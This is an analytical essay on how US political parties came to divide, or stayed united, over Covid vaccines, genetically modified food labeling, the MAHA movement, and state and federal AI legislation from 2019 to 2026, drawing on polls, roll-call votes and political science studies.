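The parties had divided over the disease itself long before that. KFF (2021), a health research nonprofit, notes that in May 2020 Republicans were already less likely than Democrats to say they wore masks and kept their distance from other people. When Gallup first asked, in July, whether people would take an approved vaccine, Democrats were far more willing than Republicans.

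The difference between the parties almost disappeared for a few weeks that autumn. Trump began saying in early September that a vaccine could be ready by Election Day. Republicans' willingness to be vaccinated rose from 37% in late August to 49% in September, while Democrats' fell to 53%. Gallup also mentions that AstraZeneca had paused its vaccine trials, and that Kamala Harris, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, said she would not take a vaccine on Trump's advice alone. The pause probably wasn't the main cause, because it should have worried Republicans too.

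Democrats' willingness recovered to 75% in late November, before the FDA had authorized a vaccine, and to 83% around the new year. Republican willingness was down to 45% by then. Joe Biden's victory and the first strong trial results had come within days of each other, so the polls can't show which reassured Democrats more.

Republicans then got vaccinated more slowly. In September 2021, 90% of Democrats, 68% of independents and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to KFF figures reported by Advisory Board (2021). Another 23% of Republicans said they would definitely not get one. Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 42% of unvaccinated adults in April 2021 and 60% by October, while the share who were Democrats or leaned Democratic fell from 36% to 17%. KFF found that party predicted whether someone was vaccinated better than age, race, education or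 insurance did.

Being unvaccinated had become a fairly good clue to a stranger's party, but being vaccinated was a weaker one because most Republicans had taken the vaccine. In October 2021, Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 41% of adults, and 59% of them had received a dose, so they were about a third of all vaccinated adults.

### Why Republicans turned away from Trump's achievement

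Trump played down the danger of Covid while promoting a vaccine against it, and Republicans had good reason to find these messages hard to combine. In KFF's October 2021 survey, 88% of unvaccinated Republicans thought the news had exaggerated how serious the pandemic was, compared with 54% of vaccinated Republicans. Someone who thinks a disease is mild has little reason to take a new vaccine for it, no matter which president paid for the research. (People may also have decided against the vaccine first and then played down the disease.)

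Responsibility for the vaccine also passed from the Trump administration to the Biden administration. Morning Consult (2025) notes that many on the right criticized the vaccine once Biden's administration was distributing it. In September 2021, Biden announced vaccination rules for large employers, which gave Republicans another reason to object, but the partisan gap in willingness to get vaccinated was already 38 points before he took office.

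Trump could perhaps have done more to change his supporters' minds. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues tested this in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) with a 27-second video made from Fox News interviews in which Trump recommended the vaccine. In October 2021 they spent nearly $100,000 showing it as a YouTube advertisement in 1,014 counties, which they picked at random from Trump-leaning counties with low vaccination rates. About 6 million people saw it.

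The average county that got the campaign recorded 103 more vaccinations than counties that did not. That makes about 104,000 extra vaccinations in total, or about one per dollar spent. The estimate is uncertain, because chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in ten if the advertisement had no effect. The evidence was weaker still when the researchers measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight.

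Even if the estimate is right, it is small next to the roughly 40 million Republicans who were unvaccinated at the time. But 27 seconds of video is very little exposure to a party leader. The strongest Trump counties responded less than the others, which is harder to explain, because a cue from Trump should have worked best there. The people still unvaccinated in those counties may have been the most determined to refuse. The experiment compared Trump's message only with no advertisement, so a message from a doctor might have worked as well.

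Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, tested a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine on 387 unvaccinated people who had voted for him. Those who watched it were 85% more likely than a control group to say they intended to get the vaccine, as opposed to saying no. The study measured intentions stated right after the video, which are easier to change than behavior.

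Trump's endorsement may have mattered more in 2020 than in 2021. Studies from the summer of 2020 had found that his endorsement of a hypothetical vaccine helped, but *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports only mixed evidence from April 2021 that he was especially persuasive to conservatives. By then about half of American adults had received a shot, so those still unvaccinated were more reluctant, and months of political argument had hardened their views. That August, some of Trump's supporters booed when he recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama.

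### Delivering a technology does not bring ownership of it

A Republican administration oversaw the development of the vaccines and a Democratic one distributed most of them, yet neither party won a clearly better reputation for handling Covid. During the 2021 wave of infections, KFF found that voters slightly preferred the Democrats' approach. Among independents, 32% preferred the Democrats' approach, 27% the Republicans', and 27% neither. These answers cover the whole pandemic, so a voter could have given Trump credit for the vaccines and still disliked the rest of his response.

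In April 2026, KFF (2026) asked voters specifically about vaccine policy and found that 41% trusted Democrats more and 25% trusted Republicans more. Trump's health secretary by then was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, whose department had just cut the list of recommended childhood shots. Many voters were probably judging Kennedy. If so, whatever credit Republicans had earned in 2020 didn't protect them from blame for what they did next.

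This fits Egan's argument that voters credit a party with an issue when they see the party prioritize it. Republicans did not keep talking about the vaccines, and Larsen and colleagues note that Trump did little to advertise his support for them after leaving office. A Republican candidate who boasted about Operation Warp Speed would have annoyed some Republicans while appealing mostly to Democrats, who were unlikely to vote Republican. A president who oversaw a great advance in AI could have the same problem if their own voters feared the technology.

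### Genetically modified food

American farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale since 1996, and by 2016 more than 90% of the country's corn and soybeans were genetically modified, mostly to resist insects or survive weed killer. That year the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reported that experts agreed GM foods were safe. But Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*, based on a survey of 1,480 adults the same year, found that only 14% thought almost all scientists agreed on this.

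Doubts about GM food were about equally common in both parties, while it was mainly Republicans who came to doubt the scientists on climate change. The Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods, and called differences of opinion about food "conspicuously not political". An earlier Pew survey had also found no significant difference by party or ideology. Worry later became more common, and by October 2019 about half of Americans thought GM foods were worse for health, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020).

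Campaigners mostly wanted GM food to be labeled. In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required companies to do this. Food and seed companies spent about $45 million opposing it, around five times what its supporters spent, and it lost with 48.6% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*. Voters in Washington state narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2013. In 2014 Oregon's measure lost by fewer than a thousand votes and Colorado's by about two to one. Yet in an AP-GfK poll reported by R&D World, 71% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favored labels.

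The votes were more partisan than that poll suggests. Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, compared results across California's voting precincts and found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of support for Proposition 37. Their model implied that only Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont and the District of Columbia would have passed it in 2012. Precinct results don't show how individuals voted, but the pattern makes it unlikely that Republicans and Democrats voted alike.

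The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk attributes the difference to the left's greater willingness to regulate business, which can divide voters who agree on how risky GM food is. People can also tell a pollster that labels sound like a good idea without considering the expense, while the campaign against Proposition 37 told voters that labels would raise their grocery bills.

Congress took up GM food labeling after Vermont passed its own law, which took effect in July 2016. Senators Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, wrote a bill that preempted Vermont's law. The bill required companies to disclose GM ingredients but let them use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Senate passed it 63 to 30, with 41 Republicans and 22 Democrats in favor (Biofortified, *Senate passes GMO labeling compromise bill*, 2016). The House then passed it 306 to 117,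 with majorities of both parties in favor (Agri-Pulse, 2016). President Obama signed it.

### Why neither party took up the issue

The 2016 GMO food labeling bill had opponents on both the right and the left. In *KEY VOTE* (2016), the conservative campaign group Heritage Action objected to a new federal requirement, and House Republicans had wanted labels to stay voluntary. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, thought the bill was too weak and told the Senate that parents had a right to know what was in their children's food, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. GMO food labeling bill passes Senate* (2016). About half of the Senate's Democrats also voted no. The party was too divided to campaign easily on labels, and both parties' coalitions later divided over AI in a similar way.

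Farm interests made the issue risky for politicians of either party. Farmers had lobbied against Vermont's law because they feared labels would put shoppers off GM crops, but they welcomed the federal bill. Kansas and Michigan both have a lot of farms, which helps explain why Roberts and Stabenow agreed. Oil and coal interests were much more closely aligned with one party.

No leader made GM food a personal cause, either. Obama promised labels while campaigning in Iowa in 2007 but did little about them until Congress sent him a bill nine years later. Voters had almost no way to tell what their party thought about GM food.

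There were also few votes to win on genetically modified food. Only 16% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats told Pew in 2016 that they cared a great deal about it, so a party could easily have lost more by offending farmers and food companies than it gained. This low interest may be partly a result of the parties' silence, because people tend to care more about an issue when politicians argue about it. It therefore explains the silence less well than the divided coalitions do, which would have discouraged politicians even if more voters had cared.

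Comparing two cases can't show which of these differences mattered. Covid vaccines also arrived during a deadly pandemic and a presidential election, and governments asked every adult to take one, while nobody had to do anything about GM food. Any of these could explain why only vaccines divided the parties. The comparison can still rule out some general claims. GM food shows that a widely feared technology can stay on the market for twenty years without dividing the parties over its safety, and the Covid vaccines show that a party can deliver a technology without coming to own the issue.

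### What "Make America Healthy Again" has changed

Since 2025, worries about food have been associated with a political leader, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. His movement, Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), which the Trump administration promotes, campaigns against food additives, pesticides and corporate influence, and questions the safety of vaccines. Polls from before and after this change can be compared, though they often asked different questions.

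On vaccines, the gap was already growing before Kennedy took office. These are the percentages who told Pew that schools should require the MMR vaccine, as Yam and colleagues report them:

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 83 | 79 | 4 |
| October 2019 | 86 | 79 | 7 |
| March 2023 | 85 | 57 | 28 |
| October 2025 | 86 | 52 | 34 |

Most of the change came between 2019 and 2023, which points to Covid more than MAHA. Ashley Kirzinger, who directs survey methodology at KFF, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the partisan divide over Covid vaccines was affecting views of other vaccines. A January 2026 KFF poll is consistent with this. Democrats were 51 percentage points more likely than Republicans to trust the safety of the Covid vaccine, compared with 30 points for the flu vaccine and 24 for the hepatitis B vaccine.

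Republicans have turned against vaccine requirements more than against the older vaccines. In October 2025, 78% of Republicans still thought the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, only 14 points below Democrats. Kennedy's supporters might turn more Republicans against these vaccines. eMarketer's *Childhood vaccine doubts increase among US consumers* reports a 2026 survey in which 65% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats wanted fewer vaccines on the childhood schedule.

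MAHA has had a clearer effect on Democrats' trust in the government's advice. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on childhood vaccines fell from 81% to 66%, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*. As in the autumn of 2020, Democrats became warier when they thought Trump's administration was interfering. Republicans' trust also fell, from 69% to 63%, even though their party was in charge.

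The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement has itself become a partisan signal. KFF found in April 2026 that 41% of adults supported it, two-thirds of them Republicans or Republican-leaning. Among Democrats who had heard of the movement, the share with a very positive view fell by 16 points between May and August 2025, according to AgroLatam's *Public Support Slips for MAHA Health Campaign*.

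The worries behind the MAHA movement have stayed bipartisan. In KFF's April 2026 poll, majorities of both parties said the government did too little to regulate food additives and pesticides. When voters were asked which party would do more to keep these safe, 31% chose Democrats, 27% Republicans and 31% neither. No earlier poll included the same question, so it is unclear whether Republicans gained from MAHA, but they did not lead on the issue after a year of campaigning by a Republican administration.

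In February 2026 Trump signed an order to protect the production of glyphosate, a weed killer that farmers spray on many GM crops. MAHA activists want to ban it, but Kennedy defended Trump. Two months later the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,639 adults about banning glyphosate on crops, and 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were in favor. Most Republicans may not have known that Trump had taken a side, since 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about glyphosate in recent months.

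## State AI laws, 2019 to 2022: where votes split and where they did not

State legislators began voting on AI laws before national party leaders had said much about the subject. As with GM food, they often had no party position to follow. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, counted 19 AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of them set up commissions, encouraged the use of AI or prepared state agencies to deal with it. Only six regulated it, and the researchers studied five of those, from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. (They left out Alabama's law on facial recognition because they could not get enough records.)

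### How an AI bill can divide the parties

Jacobson and colleagues argue that the parties divide over a new subject when something about a bill reminds legislators of an old dispute. They describe four such triggers, including how supporters define the problem and which policy tool the bill uses. For example, legislators of both parties may dislike software that rejects job applicants without explanation, but if a bill's sponsor says that it discriminates against Black applicants, they are likely to fall back on their parties' positions on race. As for the policy tool, Republicans can more easily accept requiring employers to tell applicants about the software than letting the state inspect it.

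The choice of witnesses matters too. Republicans may side with employers who testify against the bill and Democrats with civil rights groups who testify for it, while a computer scientist may persuade both parties. The remaining trigger is the existing policy field that legislators associate with the bill. If they treat it as a labor bill, they may repeat their usual arguments about employers and workers, which they might avoid if they saw it as a privacy bill.

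Political scientists call such a field a policy subsystem, meaning the legislators, agencies and lobbyists who regularly deal with a subject, along with their usual ideas about it. Jacobson and colleagues call attaching a new issue to whichever field offers the best chance of success *subsystem shopping*. In the better-known practice of venue shopping, campaigners choose an institution instead. Campaigners against police cameras, for example, are venue shopping if they go to court because the legislature has refused to help them, and subsystem shopping if they go back to the legislature and talk about schoolchildren's privacy.

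### What state legislators thought

In December 2021 the same researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey about AI. 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. They came from 44 states, not including California or Texas. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Overall, 65% of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly all (96%) agreed that AI needed careful management, though that is easy to agree with. The parties differed much more on some other questions.

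| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
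| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

As with climate change, legislators agreed more about the problems AI poses than about how to address them. Only 8% of Republican legislators thought companies should regulate themselves, while 53% wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules. Both parties gave similar support to making companies assess the risks of some AI products, but Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.

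The survey is better evidence of the large gaps than of the small ones. It reached only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could easily move a gap by 17 points in either direction. The parties clearly differed on formal regulation, policing and weapons. On social and ethical risks, the true gap could be from zero to about 20 points, so "no significant difference" doesn't show that the parties agreed. The legislators who answered the emailed survey may also have been unusually interested in AI.

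### Idaho: from racial bias to transparency

Some American courts use risk assessment tools to score how likely a defendant awaiting trial is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges can use the score when setting bail. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative in Idaho, sponsored a bill to restrict these tools. The original version, Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), would have banned them until tests showed that they were "free of bias". A tool had to predict equally well for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, with its errors balanced between the two.

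At a committee hearing, one legislator denied that the tools were biased in this way. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys also opposed the bill, arguing that cash bail already treated poor people unfairly and that the bill would delay an alternative. Supporters then put more emphasis on the tools' secrecy, because the companies that made them treated their methods as trade secrets. The bill narrowly passed the committee, and legislators later removed the bias test.

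The final version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), opened the records behind each tool to public inspection. It also let defendants see how a tool had calculated their scores and barred companies from claiming trade secrets to withhold the records in court. The House first passed the bill 66 to 2, the Senate passed it 33 to 0, and the House approved the Senate's changes 60 to 0.

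Chaney still cared about bias. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reported that Chaney preferred getting rid of the tools to using biased ones, and hoped open records would help people expose any bias. The change let groups with different aims support the same bill. ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed the bill on the grounds that the tools kept people of color in jail more often. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated it favorably for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation, under a heading about public access to government information.

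The American Bail Coalition also supported the bill, and its director helped to draft and amend it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail, which lose business when judges use a risk score to release people without bail. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an established industry can lead Republicans to support regulation if a new technology threatens that industry.

The Idaho case is good evidence that transparency was easier to agree on than bias. It is weaker evidence that the parties disagree about racial bias, because a Republican proposed the bias test and defense lawyers were among its critics.

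### Illinois: the same subject two years apart

In 2019 Illinois passed the first state law on AI in hiring. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019), employers who used AI to analyze video interviews had to notify the applicants, explain how the AI worked and get their consent. The Senate dropped a requirement that notice and consent be in writing, then passed the bill 58 to 0. The House approved the final version 115 to 0. Lobbyists for the Chamber of Commerce registered their support, perhaps because the law implied that employers could use AI if they followed a few simple steps.

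Two years later the same House sponsor, Jaime Andrade, proposed an addition to the law. Employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person would have to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and the state would check the figures for racial bias. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the proposal as "dipping our toe in the water", but some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses.

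Jacobson and colleagues describe the vote on Illinois HB 53 as an emerging partisan divide, with a small group of Republicans voting no. The bill passed 112 to 5 in the House, where it was on a list of measures that leaders expected to pass without argument, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021). The Senate vote was 43 to 11, so about a fifth of the senators who voted opposed a reporting rule that carried no penalty.

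The agreement of 2019 may have been shallow. Flowers, a Democratic representative, warned that telling applicants about the software might help employers justify using it while doing nothing about discrimination. Democrats could support a weak rule as a step toward a stronger one, while Republicans could support it hoping to avoid one. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus", which lasts only until somebody proposes the stronger rule.

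### Colorado: insurers and face scanners

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill to stop insurers from using algorithms or outside data that discriminated unfairly by race, sex, disability and similar traits. Insurers would have to test for such discrimination and report to the state, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). An insurance lobbyist told a Senate committee that unfair discrimination was already illegal. The state's insurance commissioner replied that the department couldn't afford to audit companies' algorithms, as Nieberg (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The committee approved the bill 4 to 3, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against.

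Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in support of Colorado's 2021 bill SB 169. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or wanted major changes, and no academics testified. All 25 sponsors were Democrats (LegiScan, *CO SB169*, 2021), and the bill passed on what Jacobson and colleagues describe as a party-line vote.

A year later, Colorado legislators voted on a bill that limited the use of facial recognition by government and the police and banned it from public schools until 2025, according to the Denver Gazette's *State Senate approves restricting facial recognition technology in Colorado* (2022). The bill was stricter than the insurance law, but LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows that about half of the Republican senators voted for the final version. They included some of the insurance bill's most vocal opponents.

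Six academics testified on facial recognition, and all favored restrictions. The only two witnesses against the bill came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The police disagreed among themselves. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted to pause new purchases until there were rules, while the director of an information-sharing consortium argued that the technology could make people safer if agencies used it under reasonable rules. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped, and that including schools kept the debate from becoming another argument about policing.

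Republican support in this area lasted at least two more years. In 2024, 7 of 12 Republican senators voted for another Colorado bill on AI and biometric technologies, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024).

### Which trigger mattered

The table gives the last vote in each chamber on the five laws.

| Law | Main requirement | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open the records behind courts' risk scores | 60–0 | 33–0 |
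| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants about AI and get their consent | 115–0 | 58–0 |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race and ethnicity | 112–5 | 43–11 |
| Colorado, 2021 | Test insurers' algorithms for discrimination | 41–23 | 19–13 |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limit facial recognition by government | 53–12 | 28–7 |

The two laws aimed mainly at discrimination met more opposition than the earlier laws on transparency and consent, but several possible triggers changed at once, so it is hard to say which mattered. Illinois offers the closest comparison because the state, sponsor and subject stayed the same, but the second bill addressed a new problem (racial bias) and imposed a more demanding requirement (reporting). The two Colorado bills differed in problem definition, witnesses and policy field.

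A simpler explanation that also fits most of the votes is that legislators were applying old beliefs about government and business, and it made little difference that the subject was AI. The Idaho law and the Colorado facial recognition law restricted government, and a Republican who dislikes regulating business can vote to limit state surveillance without being inconsistent. The other three laws regulated businesses, and those that required more of businesses drew more opposition.

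Studying only enacted laws also makes the parties seem to have agreed more than they did. A bill that splits legislators by party can pass if one party has enough votes alone, as Democrats did in Colorado. Where neither party has enough votes, a similar bill fails and is left out of the sample.

### Party differences across the states

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, avoided part of this problem by including bills that never became law. They examined 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and found 32 final votes to analyze. They divided the bills into those that protected consumers, for instance from discrimination, and the rest, which mostly promoted economic development.

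A model of state legislators' votes on AI bills predicted that 99.8% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans would vote yes on consumer protection bills. If the parties were the same size, a legislator who voted for one of these bills would have a 54% chance of being a Democrat, while one who voted against it would almost certainly be a Republican. The model showed no clear party difference on the other bills.

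AI votes also became more partisan over time. By 2022, party unity was higher on the average AI vote than on the average vote across all subjects. With only 32 AI votes over four years, however, a few contested bills could have caused much of the rise. Parinandi and colleagues offer no firm explanation for it.

The evidence about which states pass AI laws is less clear. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to pass one, but the link was weak, and they were not significantly more likely to introduce AI bills. States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high, possibly because legislators feared that voters would see AI as a threat to jobs.

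Later bills show a stronger pattern. Denford, Dawson and colleagues analyzed 385 bills from after 2022 in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Brookings Institution, 2026). They found the most activity in states with young populations that lean Democratic and in rich states with Democratic governors. They suggest that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, while others oppose regulation on principle. Their analysis counts introduced bills, so it is weak evidence of how Republicans vote when a bill reaches them.

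Democrats made up 33 of the 36 sponsors of Colorado's facial recognition bill, but about half of the Republican senators voted for it. Someone who heard only who sponsored the bill would take it for a Democratic cause, and could come to associate AI regulation with Democrats even while many Republicans were voting for it.

### Laws about present uses of AI

None of the five laws dealt with human extinction or loss of control. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) asked Parinandi whether states saw AI as a massive risk. Parinandi replied that they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem", and thought this was because large companies saw AI as a chance to make money. The legislator survey's closest question to catastrophic risk was about autonomous weapons and mentioned a reckless arms race. It produced the widest partisan gap in the table of survey answers, but it probably measured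 views of the military as well as AI.

The four triggers can still suggest how legislators might respond to a bill on catastrophic risk, such as one requiring companies to test powerful models before release. Defining the problem as a danger to everyone wouldn't revive disputes about race. Academics could testify for the bill, as they did on facial recognition. But compulsory testing is the kind of formal regulation that most Republican legislators in the survey didn't want, and AI developers' lobbying is now more organized than Clearview AI's was in 2022. Sponsors could choose the policy field, presenting the bill as a matter of national security, where voters tend to trust Republicans more, or of consumer protection, where Democratic and Republican legislators had already begun to vote differently on AI.

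## Federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026: Biden's order and the fight over state laws

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required AI companies to tell the government about their most dangerous models. Within weeks, Donald Trump promised to cancel it. AI policy in Washington was now associated with a Democratic president, though state legislators could still vote on AI bills without thinking of a national leader.

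### What Biden's order did

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national security. A company training a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to notify the government and share the results of its "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. At first the rule applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, probably more than any company had used by then. The rule did not give the government power to stop a release.

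This fairly mild rule was a small part of a long order. The White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has eight headings, only one of which covers safety and security. Under the others, Biden told agencies to keep landlords from using discriminatory algorithms, to develop best practices for AI in sentencing and policing, and to address workplace surveillance and job loss. Biden connected AI to several old party disputes at once, the kind of trigger Jacobson and colleagues describe in the states.

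Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar connection two days later in London, where she was attending an AI safety summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, is that not "existential for him" (Fortune, 2024)? Harris acknowledged threats to all of humanity and wanted the discussion to include present harms as well. But a skeptical listener could easily have concluded that "AI safety" was a new name for things Democrats already wanted.

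The two parties' policies were not far apart. Trump had signed the first executive order on AI in 2019, and Biden kept the policies he inherited. Aaron Cooper, who lobbied for software companies, told Fortune that there was "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches.

### Why Republicans promised to repeal it

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", saying the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". This gave Republicans a clear party cue, even if they were unfamiliar with red-team tests.

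Supporters of repeal gave more specific reasons. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order burdened small businesses and risked giving up America's lead to China. JD Vance, then a senator, argued that premature regulation would entrench the big technology companies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to extra scrutiny for models above a computing threshold, and warned that the United States would "hamstring" itself while China raced ahead.

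These are objections to a remedy, like many early Republican objections on climate change. Someone could believe AI might escape human control and still think Biden's rules would mainly protect Google from competitors.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, argued in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden's decision to bypass Congress "quickly politicized this issue" and halted the growing bipartisan progress toward a law. He may be right that a law passed by both parties would have been harder to attack as Biden's, but it is doubtful that Congress was close to passing one. More than 80 AI bills were before Congress in mid-2024, and according to TIME, none was likely to pass soon.

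The promise to repeal the order doesn't seem to have come from Republican voters. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. That wording makes caution sound attractive, so actual support was probably lower, but the poll found no difference between the parties.

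### From "safety" to "opportunity"

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". It also called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

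Vance, by then vice president, took the same message to a summit in Paris on February 11. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" before "AI safety" and told world leaders the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Although his audience was mostly foreign, he was partly continuing an American argument. He criticized the Biden administration as too risk averse and mocked Harris's London speech, according to an Associated Press story in The Journal.

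Vance added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification Hodges (2025) quoted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The more combative line circulated more widely. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, for example, uses that line to introduce the transcript.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had created the institute to test advanced models, and after the name change its staff continued to test them for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The administration apparently objected more to the word "safety" than to the testing, which is what we would expect if the word had become a partisan signal.

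### The 99–1 vote

Republicans had mostly agreed about repealing Biden's order. They divided over whether the states could write their own rules.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states with AI laws risked losing federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would undermine her state's laws, including its protection for musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She told the Senate that until Congress passed its own rules, "we can't block states from standing in the gap". She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

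The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium included supporters of preemption, such as Cruz, who voted against his own provision. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat was opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri were among the opponents. Once the moratorium was bound to fail, its other supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. Republican leaders could not hold their party together, but we can't tell from the vote how many Republicans privately wanted the moratorium.

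Trump asked Congress to try again that November, but Republican leaders failed to get a ban into the annual defense bill. California had meanwhile enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

### Trump's order against state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't override state laws by executive order alone, so the order relies on indirect methods. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some broadband money to the states on the list. The provision that senators had rejected five months earlier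 would have withheld money in much the same way.

Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission to adopt an unusual legal theory based on the federal ban on deceiving customers. Under this theory, a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive people, so federal law overrides it. Finally, Trump told his advisers to draft a national law for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers, and states' own use of AI, subjects that Republican critics cared about.

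Trump's order named only one state law, Colorado's (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). That law required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helps decide who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against it by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department argued that the law was unconstitutional because it made companies guard against unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. One of its lawyers, Harmeet Dhillon, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology".

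Colorado's law was a convenient target for the administration, because Republicans mostly agree about DEI even when they are divided on AI. California's law on catastrophic risk would have been much harder to describe as "woke". By focusing on Colorado, the administration could present state regulation in general as a left-wing project.

### What courts, states and Congress did next

The order had mixed results. Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI while the case continued, and its legislature then replaced the law. The new version drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Federal officials were still citing the old law in July, in a proposal aimed at state AI rules, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Commerce Department missed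 its March deadline, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Commerce had still published no list after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case.

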